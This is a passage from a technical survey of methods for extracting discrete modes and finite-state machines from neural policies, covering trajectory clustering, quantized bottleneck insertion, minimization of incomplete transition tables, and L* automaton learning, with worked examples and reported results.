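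These clusters could come from an agent that switches into a feeding mode, in which it responds differently to predators, or from one whose single fixed rule produces short steps wherever food is close. An operator would have only one mode to learn for the second agent.

### Clusters that are not modes

A simple altitude controller shows how two clusters can belong to one mode. Suppose it commands a vertical speed, in feet per minute, of

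2 × (selected altitude − current altitude)

An autopilot set to 5,000 feet climbs at 2,000 feet per minute from 4,000 feet and descends at the same rate from 6,000. Clustering on vertical speed will separate the climbs cleanly from the descents. But if the pilot raises the selected altitude by 100 feet, the commanded vertical speed increases by 200 feet per minute in both clusters, so they follow the same rule and should be merged. A switching linear model could merge them, since a single pair of matrices F and G fits both.

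The MD-88 incident shows the opposite error. Two climbs from 2,100 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, one with altitude capture armed and one without, would have identical altitudes, speeds and control movements until the point where capture would begin. Every window from this part of the climb therefore falls into the same cluster, and a switching linear model fits both climbs with the same matrices. But only the aircraft with capture armed will stop climbing at 5,000 feet, which is the difference the crew missed. Hidden vectors might separate the two climbs if the network stores the armed setting in its memory. Otherwise the analyst has to continue each run to the selected altitude to see whether the aircraft stops climbing.

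One way to reduce both errors is to cluster by response instead of by movement. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group runs according to the policy that could have produced them. Their method chooses k policies θ₁, …, θ_k and assigns each run i to one policy j(i) so as to maximize

Σ_i Σ_t log P(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t}, θ_{j(i)})

where s and a are the states and actions at each step. It alternates between training one imitator on each cluster and moving each run to the imitator that best predicts its actions. An imitator of the altitude controller can fit climbs and descents equally well, so separating them gains nothing.

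Hu and colleagues tested their method on eight sets of runs from known policies, using normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they match apart from the names of the groups. Compressing each run into a vector and applying k-means never scored above 0.10. Their method scored at least 0.92 on six of the sets, but only 0.12 and 0.02 on the other two. In one of those two, the policies made conflicting choices only near the start of each run, so a single imitator could fit all of them with little error. Modes that differ only briefly, such as armed and disarmed capture, would probably be hard to separate for the same reason.

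Sometimes more than one set of modes fits the recorded runs. Hu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, which we can picture as a controller that is too high or too low and moves up or down. If each run lasts one step and all four combinations of state and action occur, the modes could be "always up" and "always down", or "towards the target" and "away from the target". Both pairs explain every run perfectly. A longer run that visited both states without changing mode would distinguish the two pairs.

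### Setting the mode and watching the result

In a simulator, the analyst can intervene as well as watch. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, worked with robot policies that produce an action by refining random noise. Different noise can lead to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The noise changes at every step, however, so no single value of it stands for a strategy. Longhini and colleagues added a second network that chooses the noise according to a code z, which stays fixed for the whole run. A classifier q tries to guess the code from the states that the robot visits, and the second network earns a reward when the guess is good. This raises a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states:

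I(Z; S) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of drawing code z. With four equally likely codes, the maximum is log 4, or about 1.39. For policies trained to reach one, two or four goals, the measured values were 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06.

Changing the code while keeping the robot's state the same directly tests whether the response changes, which a passive recording often can't do. The analyst still has to choose the number of codes, and matching the true number of modes isn't always best. In one test, four goals were rotated 45 degrees around the starting point from their training positions, and four codes preserved only three of the goals. With 8 or 16 codes, one fine-tuning method kept all four, while another reliably reached only about two. Longhini and colleagues explain that the classifier can treat small differences in state as separate modes, so two codes can lead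 to the same goal.

### Checking stability

An obvious check is to repeat the analysis with different random seeds and compare the groupings. Longhini and colleagues did this with three training runs on a four-legged robot that could walk to any of four goals. The first two groupings matched perfectly, with a normalized mutual information of 1.00. The third scored 0.87 against each of them, because two of its codes led to the same goal. The adjusted Rand index, a stricter measure based on whether pairs of trajectories grouped together in one run are also together in the other, corrected for chance, fell to 0.74. The codes were numbered differently even in the two matching groupings, so mode 2 in one analysis may be mode 4 in the next.

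Some methods need many runs to work reliably. On data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Hu and colleagues' method recovered the two policies in only a quarter of single runs. They therefore repeat the clustering and keep the result that scores highest on their objective, which can be computed without knowing the correct clusters. They also found it useful to start with too many clusters and merge similar ones, but the analyst still has to choose the final number.

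The settings need to be varied as well as the seeds. If the number of clusters stays the same over a range of thresholds, window lengths and feature sets, as it did for MountainCar when the threshold changed, the groups are less likely to come from one arbitrary choice. Running the whole procedure on a random walk is another easy test, since any "modes" it finds there are artefacts of the procedure.

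Clusters can be stable and still be wrong. For example, the altitude controller's climbs and descents would form the same clusters under almost any seed. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with an agent that had to collect one of four numbered balls, placed in random order at four fixed positions. Each policy that generated the data went for a particular number. From random starts, the clustering almost always found four policies that each went to a particular position, which explained the runs just as well and were easier to learn. It recovered the policies based on number only when it started from a grouping that already scored above 0.6 against the intended answer.

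## Quantising the hidden state of a recurrent policy

Clustering doesn't change the network, so even a stable set of clusters can miss distinctions that matter to its behaviour. Another way to get discrete states is to restrict the network's memory to a small set of codes and check whether it still performs well. If it does, the codes hold enough information for the task, and a program can list them.

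### From grids to codes

Researchers were extracting state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles cut the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden vectors into a grid of boxes. They treated each box the network entered as a state, then merged equivalent states. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of units. Three intervals per unit give 59,049 boxes for ten units and about 1.9 × 10^15 for 32, although a network will enter only a few of them. Others clustered the hidden vectors instead, so the boundaries depended on where the vectors lay. Most of this work dealt with networks that recognize or predict strings. For example, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted Moore machines from a network trained to predict language.

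All these methods produce a machine separate from the network. Koul and colleagues wanted to put the discrete states inside the network, where ordinary training could correct the errors introduced by quantising. They called their method quantized bottleneck insertion.

### The 2018 algorithm

In a video game, a recurrent policy first turns the screen into a list of features f, which it uses to update its hidden state h. Getting a Moore machine out of it takes six steps:

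1. Run the trained policy and record f and h at every step. For Atari games, Koul and colleagues let the policy play normally for a random number of steps and then made it act at random 30% of the time, so that the recordings would cover more situations.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden vectors. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here, every number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
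3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that each later part of the network receives the reconstructed f or h in place of the original.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the modified network to give every action the same probability as the original network did. This was more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.
5. Run the modified network again. Each distinct hidden code becomes a state and each distinct feature code becomes an observation. Record in a table which state followed each combination of the two.
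6. Minimize the machine by merging states.

For an input x, the output of an autoencoder is

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and quantize turns each number into −1, 0 or 1. The encoder's last layer uses the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

The usual choice, tanh, is steepest at zero, which makes it hard for training to settle on a code of 0. The slope of φ at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so it maps small inputs to values near 0. An input of 0.3 gives about 0.08, compared with 0.29 for tanh. The quantize step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which leaves training no gradient to follow. Koul and colleagues therefore treat its slope as 1 during training, a method known as the straight-through estimator.

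A hidden code with 64 numbers has about 3.4 × 10^30 possible values, but only the values that occur become states, about 380 of them for the Atari game Pong.

### Tasks with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In one set of tasks, the environment switches between four modes and the policy must name the current mode without seeing it directly. When every observation reveals the mode, the smallest machine has four states. When the observations are useless and the policy has to count steps, or when an observation reveals the mode only at the moment it begins, the smallest machine has ten states because it must also keep track of time.

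Each task was tested with four combinations of code sizes, and 11 of the 12 extractions gave exactly the right machine. The other had 50 states instead of 10 and scored 98%. Inserting either autoencoder alone did not lower the score, so the loss came from their combined errors.

They also used the seven Tomita languages, one of which is the language of strings without 000. These are the numbers of states they extracted, with the accuracy on test strings where it was below 100%:

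| Strings in the language | Smallest machine | Extracted with 8 code units | Extracted with 16 code units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No 000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 115 (96%) | 4 |
| Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 12 (98%) | 11 (99%) |
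| Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be absent) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Koul and colleagues mention only the sixth language as a failure, but the fifth also failed with the smaller code. In both languages, every symbol changes the state and none resets it, so one wrong step can make every later state wrong. In the language that forbids 000, a 1 resets the count of recent 0s, which probably makes small errors less harmful.

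The two failures may have different causes. For the fifth language, the original network made no mistakes on the test strings, and doubling the code size fixed the problem. For the sixth, the network itself was only 99% accurate, so the 11-state machine could be a bad description of the network, or a good description of a network that had learned the language imperfectly. Accuracy on the language isn't enough to tell which; we would need to compare the machine's mistakes with the network's.

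### The Atari machines

Nobody knew the right machine for the six Atari games. Koul and colleagues extracted four machines for each game, using different code sizes, and compared their scores with the original network's:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimization | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
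| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Scores on Breakout fell by almost half or more because the codes reconstructed some rare but important situations badly. Without fine-tuning, the scores would have been much lower, between 25 and 85.

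These scores are weaker evidence than fidelity, because two policies can both win Pong 21–0 while choosing different actions for much of the game. Koul and colleagues don't report how often the machine and the original network chose the same action.

### Cells that nobody observed

Minimization reduces Pong's machine from about 380 states to three. Whether this means the controller is very simple depends on how minimization treats empty cells in the transition table. A table with 380 states and 374 observations has 142,120 cells, and a game that plays out the same way every time fills very few of them.

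Koul and colleagues don't explain what they did with the empty cells, but they cite a method that Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger published in 1959 for "incompletely specified" machines, which are machines whose tables have gaps. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*, set out the procedure, which they had programmed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to help design electronic circuits. For a Moore machine it works like this:

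1. List every pair of states and cross out the pairs with different outputs.
2. Cross out any pair that some input sends to a crossed-out pair, and repeat until nothing changes. An empty cell never causes a pair to be crossed out.
3. Collect the remaining states into groups in which every pair is compatible.
4. Choose enough groups to include every state, making sure that each input sends all the members of a group into a single chosen group. Each chosen group becomes one state of the new machine.

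An empty cell is therefore a "don't care", and merging can fill it with whatever makes the machine smaller. Saarland University's *MeMin*, a modern program for the same job, produces a machine that has to match the original's outputs only on input sequences for which the original is defined.

This rule makes sense for circuits. In Ebersole and Lecoq's example, the empty cells stand for transitions that can't occur, but in a table extracted from a neural network, an empty cell means only that the recordings don't contain that transition.

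For example, if the recordings contain no 000, the transition table for the four-state recognizer of strings without 000 lacks the transition from C to D. The three remaining states all accept, so no two conflict, and minimization merges them into a single state that accepts every string. This replaces a visible gap in the table, where the network's behaviour was unknown, with a wrong transition.

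Empty cells can also make the result arbitrary. Suppose a controller has three states in which the aircraft flies level. Pressing a button makes it climb in the first state and descend in the third, but nobody pressed the button in the second. The second state is then compatible with each of the others, but they aren't compatible with each other. Minimization may merge the second state with the first or the third, and this choice determines whether the extracted machine predicts a climb or a descent when a pilot presses the button in that state. The University of Washington lecture notes *22 Minimization* use a similar three-state example to show why the best grouping is hard to find. The smallest machine is easy to compute from a complete table, but Saarland University notes that the problem is NP-complete when the table has gaps, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

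Minimization didn't change the scores for the six Atari games above, presumably because a test run retraces the recorded one and never reaches the gaps. But Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, a copy of the notes published with the code for the 2018 method, lists further results in which minimization lowered the score from 198 to 115 on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and from −74 to −89 on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Both tasks have some randomness, so new runs probably reached combinations that the recordings had missed and followed transitions that merging had created. The score also fell from 4,000 to 1,890 on the Atari game Chopper Command, which is harder to explain if that game was deterministic like the others.

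### The 2021 re-analysis

Two of the original researchers later decided that minimized machines were a poor source of explanations. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that minimization merged situations with quite different meanings, because it merges whatever the table allows, whether or not the result makes sense to a person. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a single state covered an early screen full of pellets, a later one with a ghost next to the player, and another where the player was safe.

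They therefore started from the full machine and simplified only how it was drawn. For instance, they drew a long run of states with no branches as a single arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. One machine for Bowling had 630 states but only five decision points.

Then they used what they call functional pruning to test whether the decisions affected the score. At each decision point they removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they left the branch out. This pruning can change what the policy does, since its purpose is only to find out which observations the score depends on.

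In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving fixed sequences of actions that did not depend on the screen. The result was the same for policies trained with R2D2, a different learning algorithm, including one that scored about 10,000 on Ms. Pac-Man, compared with about 3,000 for the earlier policy.

In the three control tasks, which had some randomness, pruning left at least two decision points in every machine. The pruned machine for CartPole mostly switched between pushing left and pushing right according to the pole's speed and angle, which is a sensible way to balance it. In Lunar Lander, 184 of 195 decision points survived in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. The Atari result therefore seems to be due to the games rather than to a test that removes every decision point.

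### Two readings of Pong

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about Pong. In the 2018 machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the current state is, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy is memoryless and its actions depend only on the current screen. Danesh and colleagues found a machine with one decision point during play, reached once per round, where a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds determined which of three loops of actions followed. Pruning left only one loop, and the machine still won 21–0. On this reading, a fixed sequence of actions is enough to win and the screen is irrelevant.

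Both readings fit because the game is deterministic. If it always starts the same way and the policy always makes the same choices, the screen at step t is the same in every game. The action at step t can then be written in two ways:

a_t = F(t) = G(o_t)

Here F is a fixed sequence and G is a rule that uses only the screen o_t. G exists unless the same screen occurs at two steps that need different actions. With about 370 observation codes for 380 states, almost every step in the recording has its own code, so such a conflict can rarely occur. A memoryless rule would probably fit these recordings whatever the network was doing.

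Minimization also favours that memoryless rule, because it reduces the number of states and can do so by relying on observations instead. A Moore machine needs at least one state for each action, so the Pong policy, which had three actions, needs at least three states. A memoryless rule achieves this minimum, while a fixed sequence generally needs a separate state for each position.

Bowling shows how much the extracted machine depends on the observation codes. In the 2018 study, the feature autoencoder gave every screen the same code, so the machine could only keep track of time, and it had 24 to 33 states after minimization. In the 2021 study, the autoencoders produced about 500 different codes, and the minimized machines had only four or five states with 12 to 19 observations. All of these machines scored 60. The networks may have differed, but the fact that such different machines got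 the same score in the same game is a reason not to infer much from the number of states.

The ten observations in the smallest Pong machine are also odd. With only three states, if each observation leads to the same state whatever the current state is, a complete transition table can have at most three different columns. Koul and colleagues merged observations with identical columns, so they should have ended up with at most three observations. The most likely explanation is that some cells were still empty after minimization, and columns with different gaps didn't count as identical.

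Neither reading describes the original network exactly. Its choice of loop depended on the ball's position, so it wasn't playing a single fixed sequence. And a rule that reproduces one recorded game might do badly on screens that never appeared in that game.

To separate the two readings, we would have to break the link between time and the screen. We could move the ball slightly mid-rally. A policy that follows the ball will move its paddle to the new position, while a fixed sequence will continue unchanged and may miss. We could also combine the hidden state from one step with the screen from another. The modified network can compute the next state for any such combination, so this fills an empty cell by experiment instead of leaving it to the minimizer. If the resulting action depends only on the screen, the memoryless reading is right, at least for the combinations tested.

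Adding randomness may also make the machine much harder to extract. When Danesh and colleagues tried randomized Atari games, different games produced mostly different codes, and the machines consisted largely of separate chains of states. They suggest that the quantization may be inadequate, or that the networks store many fixed patterns and follow whichever is closest to the current input. If the second explanation is right, a short list of modes is unlikely to describe these networks.

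### Continuous control under disturbances

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, applied the method to a problem closer to flight, holding a simulated underwater platform in position against wave-like forces. The forces peaked at 30% to 50% above the platform's maximum thrust. Their size, period and timing changed from run to run, and the controller had to infer them from the platform's motion.

The thrust commands were continuous, so Lu and Liu quantized them too, using four code units that allow 81 different actions. They also changed how the hidden-state autoencoder learned. If Q(h) is its reconstruction of h, they minimized

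‖h − Q(h)‖ + 10‖h − Q(Q(h))‖

The second term penalizes errors that grow when a vector passes through the autoencoder twice, which matters because the hidden state passes through it again at every step. With all the codes inserted and some further training, the controller earned about 12% less reward than the original, and its position error was about 8% larger.

In 400 runs, the quantized controller used 16,931 hidden codes and 15,619 observation codes. A table of all their combinations has more than 264 million cells. The 400 runs of 200 steps can fill at most 80,000 of them, so at least 99.97% of the table was empty. Lu and Liu treat the table as incompletely specified and apply the Paull–Unger method, which reduced it to 114 states and 2,047 observations (elsewhere they report 91 states). The controller used 80 different actions, so a Moore machine needed at least 80 states.

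Since 114 states were still too many to interpret, Lu and Liu kept only those that occurred in at least 17 of 20 runs. Six remained: the starting state, with almost no thrust, and five states with full thrust in different directions. In 14 of the 20 runs, the controller settled into a repeating cycle of these states, in time with the forces. Lu and Liu compare this to a hybrid controller, which switches between a few discrete modes.

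The comparison is suggestive, but the five states differ only in the direction of thrust, and a controller with the single rule "push back as hard as possible" would also produce states like these. Dropping the less common states makes the six-state machine unsuitable for safety analysis, because one arrow can stand for a long series of steps through the dropped states.

### Later versions

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) use the extracted machine as the controller rather than as an explanation of the network. They extract the machine with a quantized bottleneck, combine it with a finite model of the environment, and run a model checker on the result. If the required property fails, they measure how random the machine's choices are at critical points to help decide whether to give the machine more memory states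 or retrain the network. The machine does not have to be faithful to the network, because the machine that passes the check is the one that runs. The guarantee still depends on the model of the environment.

More recent work has largely moved away from inserting codes into a trained network. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also verify an extracted controller but extract it by other methods. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trains a policy with a quantised code as its only memory. Koul and colleagues had been unable to train good Atari policies with discrete memory from scratch.

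*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) returns to grouping hidden vectors that lie close together, and adds a second method that pushes the network towards deterministic transitions. It proves that the resulting discrete controllers are correct, but the proofs apply to the network only if further conditions hold.

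## Learning an automaton by querying the network

Recordings of a network don't show what it does on inputs that never occurred, so minimizing a table made from them can fill its gaps with wrong transitions. If we can run the network on any input, we can fill each gap by testing the missing input. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm determines which inputs to test. She published it in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

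### The observation table

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns accept or reject for a single string. An equivalence query checks a candidate automaton, called the hypothesis, and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

The algorithm stores the verdicts in an observation table. Each row has a prefix as its label and each column has a suffix, and the cell holds the verdict on the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have the same row, no suffix tried so far separates them, and L* treats them as one state. It can build a machine once the table meets two conditions, where S is the set of prefixes that represent states:

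- **Closure.** For every prefix s in S and every symbol a, the row for sa matches the row of some prefix in S. If it doesn't, the transition from s on a has no destination, and L* adds sa to S.
- **Consistency.** If two prefixes in S have the same row, their rows still match after we add the same symbol to both. If they don't, one state would need two destinations for the same input, and L* adds a column that separates the two prefixes.

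For the language of strings without 000, L* starts with only the empty string in S and only the empty suffix as a column. It tests the empty string, 0 and 1, and all three are in the language. The rows match, so the hypothesis is a one-state machine that accepts every string. The equivalence query returns 000 as a counterexample.

*Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) describes a variant of L* that turns the suffixes of a counterexample into new columns. The suffixes here are 0, 00 and 000, but we can leave out 000, since its column would contain only rejections. The row for 0 now matches nothing in S, so L* adds 0 to S and tests its extensions, 00 and 01. The row for 00 is also new, and so is the row for 000 after that. This is the finished table:

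| Prefix | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | C |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 1 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 01 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 001 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0000 | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 0001 | reject | reject | reject | D |

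The prefixes in the top four rows make up S, and their four different patterns are the four states. The other rows supply the remaining transitions. For example, the row for 001 matches the row for the empty string, so a 1 in state C leads to A. The result is the four-state recognizer, and a second equivalence query confirms it. The whole run tested 19 different strings.

This variant never puts two strings with matching rows into S, so it doesn't need to check consistency. Angluin's original version instead adds the counterexample and its prefixes to S. With only the empty suffix as a column, 0 and 00 then have the same row, but adding a 0 to each gives 00 and 000, whose rows differ, so L* adds the column 0. The empty string and 0 still have the same row, but the rows of their extensions, 0 and 00, now differ, so L* adds the column 00 and arrives at the same table.

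A table like this meets two of the needs of mode-confusion analysis better than a table made from recordings. It defines a response to every input in every state, and its rows give each state a rough meaning. In state C, for example, the string is acceptable so far, but one more 0 would make it unacceptable.

### Answering equivalence queries with a network

To answer a membership query, we run the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. We could try random strings or use conformance testing, which derives test strings from the hypothesis automaton. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues used conformance testing in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (2022), which expands a 2018 conference paper,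 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav use the network's hidden state to find counterexamples.

The method divides the space of hidden vectors into cells and builds a second automaton whose states are the cells. It applies each symbol to the network's initial vector and records which cell each resulting vector falls in. It does the same for the first vector to reach each new cell, but not for later vectors that reach it, so one vector determines all the transitions out of its cell.

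As they build this machine, they follow the same strings through the hypothesis and note which of its states goes with each cell. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

1. The network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on the current string. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the hypothesis.
2. Two strings w₁ and w₂ reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis has no redundant states, there is a suffix s for which it accepts one of w₁s and w₂s and rejects the other. Weiss and colleagues run both strings through the network. If the hypothesis is wrong about either, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the cell contains vectors that behave differently, and they split it.

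The toy memory that recognizes strings without 000 illustrates a split. Its single number h is 0 at the start and 0.25 after one 0. Suppose L* has already found the correct four-state machine, but the partition has only two cells, with the boundary at 0.75. The empty string and the string 0 then share a cell, although the hypothesis puts them in states A and B. The suffix 00 separates these states, because the hypothesis accepts 00 and rejects 000. The memory also accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the hypothesis is right and the cell needs a boundary between 0 and 0.25. If the new boundary is too low, for example at 0.1, the string 001 will later land in the wrong cell and cause another split.

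For the first split, Weiss and colleagues take the vector that caused the conflict and the average of the vectors it conflicts with, find the ten dimensions in which they differ most, and cut each of these dimensions halfway between the two vectors' values. This gives up to 2^10 = 1,024 cells. Every later split divides one cell in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Weiss and colleagues use curved boundaries, while Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use flat ones.

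Extraction stops when the two machines agree everywhere or when it reaches a time or size limit. If it reaches a limit, Weiss and colleagues return the latest hypothesis.

The two machines can agree too early. If the toy memory starts as a single cell, the inputs 0 and 1 both lead back to that cell, which is labelled "accept". The first hypothesis also accepts every string, so there is no conflict and extraction would stop at a one-state machine. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues try 100 short random strings before accepting a hypothesis, or supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. When they extracted the language of strings without 000 from a real network, the first counterexample came from the random strings. In tests without the random strings and the large first split, most extracted machines had about two states and agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of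 strings.

### Speed and accuracy

Weiss and colleagues first trained a network with 50 hidden units on each of the seven Tomita languages. They extracted the correct machine from every network in under a second, including the networks for the two languages on which the quantized bottleneck had failed. This time, though, the network for the harder of those two languages had perfect accuracy.

They then generated 30 random languages with three or five symbols, whose smallest machines had five or ten states, and trained six two-layer networks on each. Extraction had a limit of 30 seconds. For comparison, they clustered 5,000 hidden vectors from each network with k-means, built machines with up to 31 clusters, and kept the best. These are the averages for one type of recurrent network, the LSTM, on the ten-state languages, with agreement measured on random strings of 100 symbols:

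| Hidden size | L*: time | L*: states | L*: agreement | k-means: time | k-means: states | k-means: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 s | 67.8 | 88% | 53 s | 6.4 | 65% |
| 100 | 21 s | 23.4 | 99% | 63 s | 12.0 | 75% |
| 500 | 16 s | 10.0 | 100% | 251 s | 11.6 | 89% |

The largest networks were the easiest for L*, because they had learned the languages perfectly. The smallest were only 91% accurate, and the automata extracted from them needed many extra states to describe the mistakes. The grid method from the 1990s, with every dimension of the hidden space cut in two, produced automata with tens of thousands of states. For the largest networks, these automata were so incomplete after 500 seconds that they couldn't process any of the test strings of 50 symbols or more.

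L*'s advantage over k-means is smaller than it appears in the table. On GRUs, another type of recurrent network, k-means did about as well as L* for the five-state languages. For the ten-state languages, it may have needed more clusters than the maximum of 31. For GRUs with 100 hidden units, the best machine used all 31 clusters in all ten cases, and agreement averaged 94%.

Random strings were enough to answer the equivalence queries for all seven Tomita languages, in about ten seconds each. They worked badly for balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. With that alphabet of 28 symbols, a random four-symbol string has a 1 in 614,656 chance of being (()). Given 400 seconds, L* with random strings produced machines that handled parentheses nested two or three deep, while the partition method reached a depth of eight. The partition method found each of its counterexamples in 14 seconds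 or less, and most contained only parentheses.

### Mistakes that perfect test scores had missed

Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the extraction found that it accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Each of these strings took less than four seconds to find, while testing random strings for 400 seconds revealed no mistakes. The partition method also found an unbalanced string that a network for balanced parentheses accepted, although that network had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

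An inaccurate machine can still help find the network's mistakes. After 178 seconds, the email extraction produced a 134-state machine that classified the training strings hardly better than chance. Each counterexample is still reliable because the network itself has processed the string. For a controller, a method like this could find real failures long before it produced a model suitable for proving that there are none.

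### Why agreement between the machines is not proof

When extraction stops without reaching a limit, the hypothesis agrees with the machine built from the cells. Weiss and colleagues point out that both can still differ from the network, because each cell's transitions come from a single vector, and other vectors in the same cell may behave differently after further input.

This could happen with Watrous and Kuhn's network for strings of only 1s, which was correct up to fifteen symbols but failed on a hundred 1s. If we extracted a machine from it, the initial vector and the vector after one 1 could easily fall in the same cell. The hypothesis would also stay in its accepting state, so the comparison would find no conflict and wouldn't try a second 1. It could then end with the correct two-state machine for the language, even though the network behaves differently on a hundred 1s. Trying random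 strings of up to ten symbols wouldn't expose the error either.

More cells would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. For recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a finite machine accept the same strings. Random testing, which Angluin compared with equivalence queries in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987), can support a weaker, statistical claim.

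### When no small machine exists

L* is guaranteed to finish only if the language is regular, meaning that some finite machine recognizes it. The language of balanced parentheses isn't regular, because a machine would have to count to any depth. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, but far too many to list, so in practice L* keeps producing larger approximations.

Weiss and colleagues observed this with a network trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Successive hypotheses were correct for longer and longer strings, up to 20 of each letter. By then, each new hypothesis took about a minute to build, and the 400-second limit ended the run. With three kinds of brackets, the first 24 hypotheses added new ways of nesting them. The next had 47 states, up from 26, because L* had begun to pick up the network's errors, such as accepting [([a]]). Both the language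 and the network's imperfect learning of it made the hypotheses grow, and the number of states alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Longer counterexamples make the problem worse. Sampling strings from the bracket network's own predictions produced the first counterexample in under a second, but it had 57 symbols, and L* didn't complete another hypothesis in the remaining time. Limiting the strings to ten symbols gave 23 hypotheses, but the last one accepted ]]]}, which the network rejects.

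Stopping early can still give a usable approximation. On networks that had learned their languages with only 74% to 79% accuracy, the hypotheses after 1,000 seconds agreed with the networks on 81% to 90% of strings. These hypotheses had 728 to 830 states on average, though ten states would have been enough for the languages themselves. Weiss and colleagues return the hypothesis because the machines built from the cells agreed with the networks on only 61% to 70% of strings.

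Most of the time went into filling the observation table, and newer learning algorithms may shorten this step. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) reports that one of them, L#, outperforms L*. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) also used the KV algorithm, which produces a hypothesis for each new state and can therefore stop early when a network's behaviour isn't regular. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* describes building a machine from the unfinished table when time runs out, so that the machine also reflects the latest answers.

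Another solution is to learn a richer model, such as a visibly pushdown grammar, which can match brackets to any depth. An earlier extension of L* extracts such grammars from recurrent networks, but it tests only balanced strings and assumes that the network rejects all others. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, adapted the method to use only a network's accept-or-reject outputs, so they could apply it to a transformer trained on balanced parentheses. The grammar they extracted had two rules and was exactly the grammar of balanced parentheses.

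They then ran the transformer on the unbalanced strings that the method had assumed it would reject, and it accepted 33 of 78. When they added the transformer's verdicts on such strings to the table and continued the learning, it accepted unbalanced strings in 9,535 of 12,001 tests. Fifteen control targets, designed to reject every unbalanced string, accepted none in 24,228 tests. The learning algorithm chose the strings, so these results aren't error rates, but they show that a clean grammar can be completely wrong about inputs that its extraction method never tests. Treating an empty cell in a transition table as a "don't care" is the same mistake.

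### Extending L* to probabilities

Many sequence models give a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a string. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extends L* to these models. Each cell in the observation table contains the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. The probability of the whole string would be less useful because it is close to zero for every long string, which makes long strings hard to tell apart.

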